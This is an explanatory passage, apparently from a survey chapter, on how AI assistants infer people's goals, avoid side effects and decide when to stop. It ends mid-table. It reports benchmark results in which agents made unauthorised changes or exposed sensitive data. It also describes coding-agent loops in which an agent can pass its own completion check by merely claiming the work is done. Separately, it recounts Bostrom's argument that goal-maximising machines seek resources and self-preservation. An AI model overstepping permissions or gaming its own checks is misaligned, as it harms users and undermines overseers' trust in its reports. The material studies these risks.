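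The set-up is an assistance game, in which a human and an assistant receive the same reward but only the human knows what earns it. Each block that either player places or breaks correctly earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1 point. (The formula printed in Laidlaw and colleagues' paper has the opposite sign, but their description is clear.) If the assistant is right about a block with probability p, placing it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so it should act only when it is more than half sure. An untrained assistant is almost never that sure. Trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the assistant learned that building usually loses points and built next to nothing.

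AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on it. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. From everything that has happened so far, a neural network predicts which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search program then uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions. After many games with a simulated builder, the network trains on what happened, and the cycle repeats.

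How the builder was simulated mattered a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and compared eight models of how people build. The two models that chose actions purely to maximise reward predicted people's actions least accurately and built far too fast. One of these models was an approximation of the noisily rational model. After three minutes, one of the two had finished 79% of a house, while real people had finished 25%. The researchers settled on a model that imitates the recordings and uses search to correct its errors.

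AssistanceZero placed about 26% of the structure when helping this simulated builder with houses it had not trained on, and it cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper placed about 3%. Sixteen people then built a house alone and with three helpers, without knowing which was which. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0, and they needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke off a block or two, it removed the rest of the row.

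Nobody spoke to this assistant, so we can't tell from the experiment how much a stated goal would have helped. The goal space is so large that a sentence ruling out all but one in a trillion structures would still leave 10^388. But houses are regular, so "stone walls, four blocks high, with a flat roof" would determine many of the blocks before the person had laid any. Without speech, the assistant learns the material from the first blocks, and the height only when the person stops building upwards or breaks something off. Words help less with details such as where each decoration goes, which the person can show more quickly than describe. The gem puzzles, by contrast, had only four goals, and one sentence usually ruled out two.

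### Every message as a choice

Statements, choices and corrections look like different kinds of evidence, but Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give one formula for all of them. Whatever a person does, they could have done something else, so the robot can treat it as a choice from a set of options. Each option stands for some robot behaviour, and the link between the two is called the grounding. If r is the person's reward function and ψ(c) is the behaviour that option c stands for, the noisily rational model gives

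P(c | r) = e^(β × r(ψ(c))) / sum of e^(β × r(ψ(c′))) over all options c′.

The paper doesn't treat a choice between two end states separately, but it fits the same pattern:

| What the person does | Options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| States a goal | Everything they might have said | All behaviour consistent with the sentence, with equal probability |
| Chooses between two end states | The two states | All behaviour that leads to that state |
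| Compares two trajectories | The two trajectories | The trajectory itself |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping where it is, or carrying on |
| Leaves the shoes lined up by the door | All the ways they could have left the room | Whatever people would have done to leave it like that |

When a person states a goal, the formula takes account of what they didn't say. Suppose a suitcase could stand in four places in the hall, one of them by the front door. The owner either wants it by the front door or doesn't mind which of the four places it is in, and the robot considers these two possibilities equally likely. A suitable place is worth 1 and any other place 0. The owner can say "in the hall" or "by the front door".

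For an owner who wants the front door, "by the front door" scores 1 and "in the hall" scores 0.25 on average, because the robot might choose any of the four places. With β = 4, this owner would say "in the hall" only e¹/(e¹ + e⁴), or about 5%, of the time. For an owner who doesn't mind, both sentences score 1, so this owner says each half the time. After hearing "in the hall", the robot is therefore 91% sure that any place will do. A literal listener would learn only that the suitcase belongs somewhere in the hall.

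The robot can then show the owner two pictures, one of the suitcase by the front door and one of it by the stairs. An owner who wants it by the front door picks the first picture 98% of the time, and one with no preference picks it half the time. Choosing the front door raises the probability that the owner wants it there from 9% to 16%, while choosing the stairs lowers it to 0.3%. The robot needs several front-door choices to overturn what it inferred from the sentence.

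The same formula can help a robot decide what kind of feedback to ask for. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most informative while the robot knew little, and comparisons were better for refining its estimate later. The robot can also learn from which kind of feedback a person chooses. If someone hits the off switch instead of correcting the robot in words, that suggests they wanted it to stop at once.

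### A wrong model of the speaker

The 91% in the suitcase example assumes that the owner considered saying "by the front door". If the owner says "in the hall" out of habit, whatever they want, the words give no evidence about which place they mean. The correct probability is then 50%, and the robot's false assumption has made it overconfident by 41 percentage points. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies errors about the options people choose from, and reports that some kinds make no difference on average while others change what the robot infers. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the more general point that what a robot should conclude from one human action depends on the human's entire policy, including what they would have done with a different goal.

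In an example from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019), a person walks along a pavement beside some grass, and a robot has to work out whether it may walk on the grass. Someone who is just going somewhere might use the pavement even if walking on the grass is allowed. Someone who is trying to teach the robot would cross the grass if that were allowed, so their staying on the pavement means it isn't. The paper calls the first person literal and the second pedagogic, and names each robot after the kind of person it expects. Milli and Dragan looked at whether it is worse for a robot to mistake a literal person for a pedagogic one or the reverse. Both robots use Bayes' rule, so even the literal robot makes inferences.

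Milli and Dragan prove that a literal robot with a pedagogic person always does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. The proof compares both pairs with a literal robot and a literal person. Replacing the literal person with a pedagogic one can't make the result worse, because a pedagogic person is defined as one who does at least as well with the literal robot. Replacing the literal robot with a pedagogic one instead can't make the result better, because the literal robot is already the best possible partner for a literal person.

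They then used recordings of 60 people crossing grids of coloured tiles, in which each of three colours was either safe or lost them points. Some participants knew that a learner would watch them. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But even with the teachers, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, though the difference wasn't significant. Only 70% of the would-be teachers behaved more like the model of a teacher than like the model of someone just crossing the grid. Using a model that predicted their behaviour better didn't improve the robot's guesses.

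This is a reason for caution about what a speaker left unsaid, but not a reason to avoid using actions as context, which gave CLIPS most of its lead over the words-only version. Recent work also tries to replace the assumptions with data. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes that inference can be very sensitive to a wrong model of behaviour, and proposes training on cases where the reward is already known, so that the system learns directly how behaviour relates to goals. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) deals with people who misjudge what they see, such as a reviewer who overlooks a security hole in code. The system can sometimes still recover what the reviewer values if it knows what the reviewer believes.

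### Goals missing from the list

Suppose the person in the kitchen is clearing out the cupboard to paint it. The robot has only the two table-setting goals on its list, and what it sees has a likelihood of 0.02 under the first and 0.001 under the second. Since the probabilities of the two goals must add up to 1, the robot becomes 95% sure of the first. The only warning is that both likelihoods are tiny, which the final percentages don't show. A robot that also checks the likelihoods can tell that something is wrong and ask.

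A longer list of candidate goals helps, and researchers now often have a language model write it. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), the language model proposes what an agent might prefer and estimates what the agent would do in each case. The method then uses Bayes' rule to weigh the proposals as the agent moves between restaurants. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses both actions and language as evidence, without restricting the robot to known recipes. One of its comparison methods uses only conversation. A language model plays the user under each candidate goal to test how well that goal explains what the user said, and the system adds and drops candidates during the conversation. Goals can also change partway through a task, and *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*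 (2026), which covers robots that a person partly steers, lets the inferred goal change from one subtask to another, such as opening the oven. Earlier systems of this kind often allowed only locations or behaviour they had seen before.

These systems rely on the language model to judge what a person with a given goal would say. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) observes that many language models interpret language literally when the meaning depends on context. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) compared prompts that required strictly literal interpretation with prompts that invited inference, and reports that models struggle to cooperate in this way when the participants know different things. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still reports that models score well below people on such tests, but the comparison it cites is from 2024.

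### Obeying and interpreting

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses what a person loses when a robot always obeys. In its model, a person who sometimes makes mistakes gives a series of orders, and the robot can either follow each one or do what it estimates the person would prefer. If the robot's model of the person is right, the best policy is never worse on average than blind obedience, and it is better whenever the person is not perfectly rational. As the robot learns, it follows fewer orders, until it follows only those that are the best choice.

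The conclusion changes if the robot's model leaves out a feature the person cares about. In simulations, a robot with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features did less harm, since they made the robot more obedient and it still learned the right preferences eventually. Milli and colleagues also propose a test in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have chosen the same action if that order were all it knew about the person. A robot with the right features would nearly always have chosen the same action, so if the actions often differ, the model is probably missing something and the robot keeps obeying. They recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now.

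Their calculation counts only the results of the robot's actions and gives no value to obedience itself. But someone who asks for one red key and receives two may find that presumptuous, even if they needed both. A robot could act on an inference when doing so still fulfils the request, as with fetching a second key, but not when it overrides the request, as with bringing plates to someone who asked for glasses.

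In Bayes' rule, the likelihood assigned to a slip of the tongue determines whether a person's actions can outweigh their words. If it is 0.003, "bring three glasses" favours glasses over plates by 100 to 1. Each action like opening the cutlery drawer favours plates by 4 to 1, so after four of them the odds are 256 to 100 for plates, and the robot brings plates. If the programmer sets the likelihood to 0, the robot brings glasses whatever the person does, though it can still use their actions to interpret an ambiguous word like "those".

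## What a stated end state leaves out

A robot can infer a goal from words and actions only if the person says or does something relevant, and people seldom mention things they already have and expect to keep. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who asks a household robot to go to a purple door. A vase stands on the shortest path. The robot meets the goal condition by reaching the door, whether or not it breaks the vase. Even the "all else being equal" reading of goals doesn't rank these two outcomes.

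### Why a list of exceptions fails

Alice could add "and don't break the vase", but the room also contains a lamp, a carpet and a sleeping cat, which she would have to mention too. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a similar difficulty in 1969, now known as the frame problem. A formal description of an action has to specify everything the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues note in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) that designers usually add penalties one at a time, which covers only the damage they foresaw or have already observed.

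A ban on all change fails too. Some goals require other changes, as making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and some things change by themselves. In one of Shah and colleagues' tests, a toy train runs around a track. A robot penalized for any difference from the starting state breaks the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. The robot therefore needs a way to tell which changes matter.

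### Evidence in the room

Shah and colleagues start from the fact that Alice was living in the room before the robot came. If she didn't care about the vase, she would probably have knocked it over by now. Similarly, Jeon and colleagues suggest that a robot finding a pristine carpet beside a paved path can infer that people have been avoiding the carpet.

The method, reward learning by simulating the past, uses the noisily rational model of a person. For each set of preferences Alice might have, the robot adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that would have left the room as it is now:

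P(room now | preferences) = sum of P(past | preferences) over all pasts that end in this room.

Suppose Alice has crossed the room five times and could choose each time between two equally short routes, one of them through the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, the probability that it survives all five crossings is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If she avoids it 98% of the time, the probability is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. An intact vase is therefore about 29 times as likely under the second explanation. If the carpet looks the same however often she walks on it, the robot can't learn from its appearance whether she cares about walking on it.

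The robot then adds the inferred reward to the one Alice specified, with a weight the researchers tuned. They compared this method with three others in small grid worlds. One of them, relative reachability, penalises the robot for making states harder to reach than if it had done nothing.

| Test | Specified task only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
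| Vase on the shortest path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train that moves by itself | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, with no task specified | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train that needs a battery, which the task doesn't mention | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase that Alice never went near | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the battery test, the robot sees that one of two batteries is gone and the train is still running. It infers that Alice wants the train to run and puts in the other battery when needed. The two penalty methods treat using up a battery as damage.

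The last test shows the method's main weakness. Alice's route was nowhere near the second vase, so the vase would have survived whatever she wanted, and the robot broke it. When the researchers didn't tell the robot where Alice had started, it considered pasts in which she might have hit the vase, and the robot steered around it.

The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been there. If it overestimates, it still learns what to avoid, but it misjudges what she wants done. For example, if it assumes she took 100 steps to pick two apples, it will infer that she doesn't care much about apples. Shah and colleagues also question whether a robot should perform inferred tasks, since it might do those instead of the task Alice set. Some things people value don't result from anyone's effort. Nobody arranged for the atmosphere to contain oxygen, so the robot wouldn't infer that people want it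 there.

The original algorithm needed hand-written features, a complete model of the environment and few enough states to enumerate. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced most of these requirements with learned models that run backwards from the observed state. From a single state of a simulated two-legged "cheetah" balancing on its front leg, their method could infer how the cheetah had got there and reproduce the skill. They still needed a simulator. They also note that if Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, its state is poor evidence of how clean he would like it to be, and better models won't change this.

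### Keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna and colleagues don't try to infer what Alice likes. They assume that side effects matter because someone may want the robot to do something else later in the same place. A robot that has broken the vase can't put flowers in it. They therefore add a bonus for the ability to carry out future tasks. In its basic form, the bonus at the end of the current task is

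β × average over possible future tasks of γ^(steps needed),

where a task that has become impossible counts as 0 and β sets the importance of the future. The possible tasks are simply all the states that someone might ask for, each equally likely. The robot also collects smaller bonuses along the way.

Suppose the direct route to the purple door takes four steps and breaks the vase, and the detour takes six. Afterwards there are ten possible tasks, each five steps away, and half need the vase. With γ = 0.9, their average value is 0.59 if the vase is whole and 0.295 if it is broken. Counting only the final bonus, with β = 1 the direct route is worth 0.9⁴ × 1.295, or 0.850, and the detour is worth 0.9⁶ × 1.59, or 0.845. The robot therefore breaks the vase. With β = 2, the values are 1.04 and 1.16, and it takes the detour. The researchers choose the highest β at which the agent still completes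 its task.

An older approach rewards only the ability to return to the starting state. The agent loses that bonus as soon as the task requires anything irreversible. Once the cook has broken an egg, setting fire to the kitchen does not reduce the reward any further. The future-task bonus still distinguishes the two, because a burnt kitchen rules out far more tasks than a broken egg.

Rewarding future options creates a new problem, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with a sushi restaurant. A dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer who will eat it. Eating the dish would make every future task that involves it impossible, so the robot takes it off the belt. To prevent this, the researchers compare the robot with an imaginary one that did nothing from the start. The robot gets credit for a future task only if the imaginary robot could also complete it, and only as much as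 the slower of the two would earn. Since the customer eats the sushi if the robot does nothing, saving it earns no credit.

| Bonus | Takes the sushi | Breaks the vase | Pushes a box into a corner | Traps boxes while collecting two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

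The figures are average incidents per attempt, with the bonus computed from exact tables of values. When a neural network estimated the values instead, the last method averaged 0.12 incidents with the vase, 0.22 with the box and 0.53 with the coins. Only the neural network could handle a version with three coins, where it averaged about one incident per attempt.

Whether a robot has a reason to avoid a side effect can depend on what its actions are compared with. At each step, some related methods compare the robot's action with doing nothing from then on. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so these methods give the robot no reason to close it. A method that compares the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had never left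 the house does give it a reason.

"Doing nothing" is hard to define for a machine that others rely on, and Krakovna and colleagues leave the definition open. Their proof that the comparison prevents interference covers only deterministic environments. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that this method and a related one, attainable utility preservation, protect the agent's own options. For example, a robot that locks the linen cupboard and keeps the key has lost none of its own options, even though its owner can no longer open the cupboard.

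Attainable utility preservation penalises actions that greatly change how well the agent could pursue a range of other objectives. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this method, replacing the penalty's fixed weight (the counterpart of β) with one that the system adjusts during operation to keep the violation rate within a guaranteed limit. All such measures require knowing what state the world is in. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) concludes that they apply only to fairly simple environments such as grid worlds, because advanced agents work in places they can't fully observe.

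### Broken vases in the office

In office software, a tester can instead list the permitted changes and count any other change as damage, because an agent can change emails, calendars and support tickets only through a limited set of operations. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for 201 tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to reply to a customer about an outage, and a linked internal ticket also exists. An agent that replies and then comments on the ticket has met the goal but also made a change it wasn't permitted to make.

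Eleven models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. The 12.8% figure overstates the problem because it includes ambiguous tasks with no end state to check. On tasks with a clear request, 4.1% of successful runs caused damage. Models with similar success rates differed a lot. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4, which both now have successors, met the goal about equally often, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. A test that checked only the end state would have rated the two about the same.

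### Goals that an agent can finish

End states appear to have a safety advantage over rewards, because a goal condition also specifies when the agent should stop. A robot that earns a point for each suitcase it delivers always has a reason to look for another.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that this advantage can disappear. A machine whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips may be 99.9% sure that it has succeeded once it has counted a million, but it could have miscounted. If each recount halves the remaining doubt, ten recounts reduce it from one in a thousand to about one in a million, but no number of recounts reduces it to zero. A machine that only maximises the probability of its goal therefore always has a reason to count again, build better counting equipment and guard the paperclips. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists acquiring resources and self-preservation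 among the aims that help with almost any end goal.

The assumption about maximising is standard. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an optimal goal-conditioned agent as one whose policy maximises the probability of achieving each goal. The argument also requires the agent to be uncertain whether the goal holds. If the agent can see the complete state of the world, the probability reaches 1 and can't be improved, unless something could later undo the result. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey of planning under uncertainty, notes that when the agent can't observe everything, the plan most likely to reach a goal can be infinitely long.

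In the 1990s, planning researchers found that one remedy was to accept any plan whose probability of success exceeds a threshold. The threshold has to apply to the probability, because a machine asked for "about a million" paperclips could still increase the probability that the number was about a million. With a threshold of 95%, the machine may stop after the first count. But a plan that turns the whole factory into a counting laboratory also exceeds 95%, and the threshold gives the machine no reason to avoid it.

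Some researchers therefore try to remove the drive to maximise. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) lets the designer require that each desired event have a probability of at least α, where α is below 1, and each undesired event a probability of at most β. The agent can choose an action freely and then mix in others that bring the expected results back into the permitted range. Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, has the agent pick at random from its best options. If it picks from the best 100 plans and two are harmful, the agent chooses a harmful plan 2% of the time. A maximiser always chooses the top-ranked plan, even if that plan is harmful. Krakovna and colleagues object that quantilization still leaves some chance of choosing a harmful plan.

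A third method keeps the agent's behaviour close to that of a trusted policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) finds that the limit on how far the agent can depart from that policy has to be fairly tight if the policy was learned by imitation, partly because its predictions of what the demonstrator would do must be uncertain in unfamiliar situations.

The designer can also penalise effort. Suppose success is worth 1 and each recount carries a penalty of 0.0001. The first recount adds 0.0005 to the probability of success, the second 0.00025, the third 0.000125 and the fourth about 0.00006, so the machine stops after three. Even if success were worth a thousand times as much, it would stop after 13. This works well, but the designer again has to state what success is worth relative to the penalties, as with a reward function. The penalties must also cover what the agent takes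 from others. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* cites a proof by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that, when resources are limited, optimising some of the things people care about can be arbitrarily bad for the things left out.

The owner can also ask for less, such as "Count the paperclips once on this scale and report the result by noon." This instruction describes a task instead of a fact about the world, so the machine can complete it even if the total remains in doubt, but the owner accepts the risk of a miscount. An end state is therefore safer than an open-ended reward mainly when it comes with a rule for stopping, a limit on means, or both.

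### Leaving out the goal, the context or the rules

Limits on how an agent may reach a goal protect only what the person remembers to include. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when parts of a request are missing or ambiguous. They adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and summarising access logs, and wrote seven versions of each, one complete and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing.

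- **Goal.** The complete request asks for the number of lines in a file. The ambiguous one asks for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the one with the goal missing only says where the file is.
- **Context.** The complete request for a sales report names the authoritative source and shows how to submit the result. The ambiguous one refers to "available task sources", and the third also leaves out the instructions for submitting.
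- **Constraints.** The complete request to find meeting times forbids the agent to open protected profiles and validation packets. The ambiguous one forbids only clearly secret material, while the tool descriptions present the same profiles and packets as useful for the submission. The third has no ban.

Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with context and run its tools, for a total of 20,160 runs. Completion means the agent produced the required result by the required steps, compliance means it broke none of the rules in the complete version, and success means both.

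| Version | Completion | Compliance | Success | Runs with a question | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
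| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

On average across the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints lowered completion by 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0. Unclear context also left most work unfinished, and it added the most tokens (the units in which models process text), about 67,000 on top of an average of 107,000. One likely reason is that the agents had to search through and compare possible sources.

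Huang and colleagues scored every run against the rules of the complete version, including rules the agent had never received, so the fall in compliance doesn't by itself show disobedience. The meeting request without constraints even includes the instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", and an agent that follows it breaks the hidden rule. The 4.7% therefore measures how often agents happened to follow a rule they hadn't been given. The ambiguous version is a better test of judgement because it keeps some of the ban, though its tool descriptions still encourage breaking it. The completion scores have a similar weakness, since nobody could know from a file's location that the user wanted its lines counted.

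The results still show how requests fail. Most agents did little harm when the request omitted the goal, but they also finished little. When it omitted the constraints, they finished as often as with the complete request, but used whatever they could access. In one combination of model and harness, the agent exposed sensitive data in 95.0% of runs without constraints and 0.7% of runs with the complete request. A user who looked only at the meeting times would have noticed nothing wrong. Developers complain of similar behavior in real coding sessions.

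### Why agents seldom ask about rules

Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so the last column of the table is an estimate. For every run in which the agent asked a question, Huang and colleagues replaced the result with the average of the same system's runs on the complete version of the task. When the goal was missing, agents asked in 31.8% of runs, and the replacement raised success by about 76 points in those runs, or about 24 points across all runs (0.318 × 76). When the constraints were missing, agents asked in only 4.9% of runs, and the replacement raised success by about 65 points in those runs, or about 3 points across all runs (0.049 × 65).

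An answer would thus have helped almost as much in both cases, but agents asked more often when the goal was missing than when a rule was. An agent without a goal soon notices that it doesn't know what to produce, whereas an agent without a rule can complete its task with working tools and see no sign that a rule is missing. For the same reason, leaving the goal out may be better than stating it vaguely when someone is there to answer. Agents did worse with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one, but they asked about the missing goal more than twice as often, and the estimates suggest they would do better with it if they got answers.

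The estimates are probably too generous. They assume that an agent recovers all the missing information by asking any question, so one that asks about the file format gets credit for learning which files are off limits. They also ignore rules the agent broke before it asked. Agents using the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three harnesses, so a model's tendency to ask depends partly on the software around it.

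Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, did provide answers. They removed one or two pieces of information from requests in three existing benchmarks, which gave 285 incomplete requests, and let agents question a language model that played the user. It knew the complete request but answered only questions about what was missing. These are average success rates, where success means at least one good result in three attempts:

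| Benchmark | Complete request | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using many different tools) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

These results appear to contradict AM-Bench on constraints because the word covers different things in each. On MCP-Atlas, answers raised success from about 33% to 72% when a constraint was missing, a larger gain than for missing goals. Pu and colleagues use "constraint" for thresholds, filters and methods, such as what counts as a "top" customer. An agent can't list the top customers without deciding this, so it can tell that something is missing. If a ban on opening a file is left out, nothing in the request shows that it is missing.

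### When a question is worth asking

Questions interrupt people, so an agent shouldn't ask about everything. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, and both gained 32 points. Pu and colleagues also changed what Sonnet was told about the user. It asked 124 questions when told that the user was a busy executive, and its average score for partial progress rose by 16.7 points. With the original instructions, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When told that a supervisor was waiting beside it, it asked 266 and gained 25.6, so the 80 extra questions added only 2.3 points.

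A simple rule is to ask when the chance of being wrong, multiplied by the harm a mistake would do, exceeds the inconvenience of the question. Suppose an agent is 90% sure which of two emails to forward, a mistake would take 30 minutes to fix, and answering a question takes the user one minute. The expected loss from guessing is 0.1 × 30 = 3 minutes, so the agent should ask. Models often don't ask when they should. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, models acted without asking in 38.8% of the runs on ambiguous tasks, even though they had been instructed to ask if a request was ambiguous.

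The rule can't help with a constraint that the agent has never considered. If the agent puts the chance that a file is off limits at zero, the expected loss is also zero, however serious the breach. The type of action, rather than the agent's doubt, then has to trigger the question. For example, a harness could require permission before the agent opens credentials, deletes anything or writes to someone outside the company. Huang and colleagues recommend that developers support questions before any action that depends on an unresolved requirement, and that users with little time start by stating what the agent may do and which data it may use. They didn't test either recommendation.

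In their work on side effects, Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot could also use what it has inferred from the room to tell Alice about a conflict and ask her what to do. Before setting off for the purple door, it would predict that its shortest path would break a vase, notice that the vase has survived years of Alice walking past, and ask whether she minds if it takes the longer way round.

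## Coding agents that work until a stated condition holds

Many developers now leave their coding agents to work alone for hours, with nobody there to answer the agents' questions. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released features that let users describe the end state they want as a completion condition. Each time the agent finishes a turn, a grader, which may be the agent itself, checks the condition. If it doesn't hold, the software sends the agent back to work.

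A condition like "all the tests pass" has the same form as "the suitcase is in the hall". But a coding agent runs the tests, reports the results and can often edit the test files, so it produces much of the evidence the grader relies on.

### Goals in Codex

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, noted the launch of its Goals feature on 30 April and compared it to the "Ralph loop", in which developers run an agent on the same prompt repeatedly. Vaughan (2026), in *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem*, reported that the feature became generally available on 21 May.

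As OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes it, the loop has four steps:

1. The user types `/goal` and the outcome, such as "Reduce p95 latency below 120 ms without regressing correctness tests".
2. Codex works for one turn. It might read the code, change a slow function, and run a benchmark and the tests.
3. When the turn is over and no message from the user is waiting, the software inserts a prompt that brings Codex back to the goal. Before Codex may call the goal complete, it has to compare the goal with concrete evidence, such as changed files, test results and benchmark output.
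4. If the evidence falls short, Codex starts another turn. If it is sufficient, Codex marks the goal as complete and the loop ends.

The same model therefore does the work and audits it. It can open any file and rerun any command during the audit, so it has better access to the evidence than an outside reader would. But it may also repeat any mistake it made while working.

The loop also ends or pauses when the user pauses or clears the goal or interrupts the work, when Codex meets an obstacle that only the user can remove, or when the token budget runs out. If the budget runs out, Codex should summarise its progress instead of calling the goal complete. If Codex uses no tools during a turn, the software doesn't start the next turn automatically, which prevents Codex from generating text indefinitely without acting.

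OpenAI's two guides give users different impressions of how strict the audit is. The longer one warns that Codex shouldn't mark a goal complete just because it believes the work is probably done. The other, *Follow a goal*, tells users that Codex stops when it is "confident" that it has reached the stopping condition, and that they don't need to monitor it.

Codex can also write the goal. OpenAI suggests describing the work in plain language, asking Codex for a draft and tightening it before starting. The security company Trail of Bits' most repeated tip in *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) is to have Codex write the prompt from a description of the likely attacks. A few of its engineers have stopped typing goals by hand. This saves effort, but a user who doesn't review the draft lets the agent choose the standard for its own work.

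### The goal command in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a command with the same name but checks the condition differently. The user types `/goal` and a condition of up to 4,000 characters, and Claude starts work immediately. At the end of each turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a second, smaller model. This evaluator returns one of three verdicts with a short reason. "Met" ends the loop as a success, and "impossible" ends it as a failure. "Not yet met" starts another turn, in which Claude uses the reason as guidance.

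The evaluator can't run commands or open files, so Anthropic advises users to choose conditions whose proof will appear in the conversation. "All tests in test/auth pass" is suitable because the evaluator can read the results once Claude has run the tests. "Finish the project" works badly because Claude can satisfy it just by saying that the project is finished, as the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) points out.

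Even with a good condition, the evaluator can misjudge whether it holds. Suppose Claude runs the tests, they all pass, and it then tidies the code. The conversation shows every test passing, but those results are from before the edit. A careful evaluator might notice this and ask for another run, but it cannot check for itself whether the tests still pass.

The user can clear a goal at any time. An error that only the user can fix, such as an exhausted credit balance, also clears it. If Claude answers the evaluator for several turns without using a tool, the loop stops but the goal remains set. Setting a goal doesn't change which actions need the user's permission, so an agent in manual mode still asks before running an unapproved command.

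Any limit on the number of turns has to be part of the condition. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) gives the example of bringing a homepage's Lighthouse score, a measure of web-page quality, to 90 or above and stopping after five tries. The evaluator judges from the conversation how many tries Claude has made. Taken literally, the condition "the score is 90, or five tries are over" also holds after five failures, so a log entry may mark the goal as achieved when Claude has only run out of tries.

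### Outcomes in Claude Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents is a service for developers who run agents on Anthropic's platform. Anthropic opened the service's Outcomes feature to developers in May. The feature requires a description of the result, such as a spreadsheet that values the retailer Costco by its expected cash flows, and a rubric, which is a list of criteria for judging the result. In Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the rubric for the spreadsheet requires revenue data from the last five financial years, projections for at least five more, and a separate sheet for the main assumptions.

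After the agent produces a version, a grader scores it on each criterion separately. The grader has its own context window, so it doesn't see the agent's arguments for its choices and can't be swayed by them. It explains what passed and failed, and the agent revises the work.

The loop ends when the work satisfies the rubric, the user interrupts it, or the agent reaches the maximum number of rounds (3 by default, 20 at most). It also ends if the rubric doesn't fit the work, for instance because the rubric contradicts the description.

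A user who has no rubric can give Claude an example of good work and ask it to turn the example's strengths into criteria. This resembles training a success classifier on examples, except that the user can read the criteria and correct them. If the example is a spreadsheet that happens to have blue headings, the user can delete any criterion about them before the agent starts.

### Three kinds of check

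| | Goals in Codex | Goal command in Claude Code | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user writes | An objective, preferably with evidence and limits | A condition | A description and a rubric |
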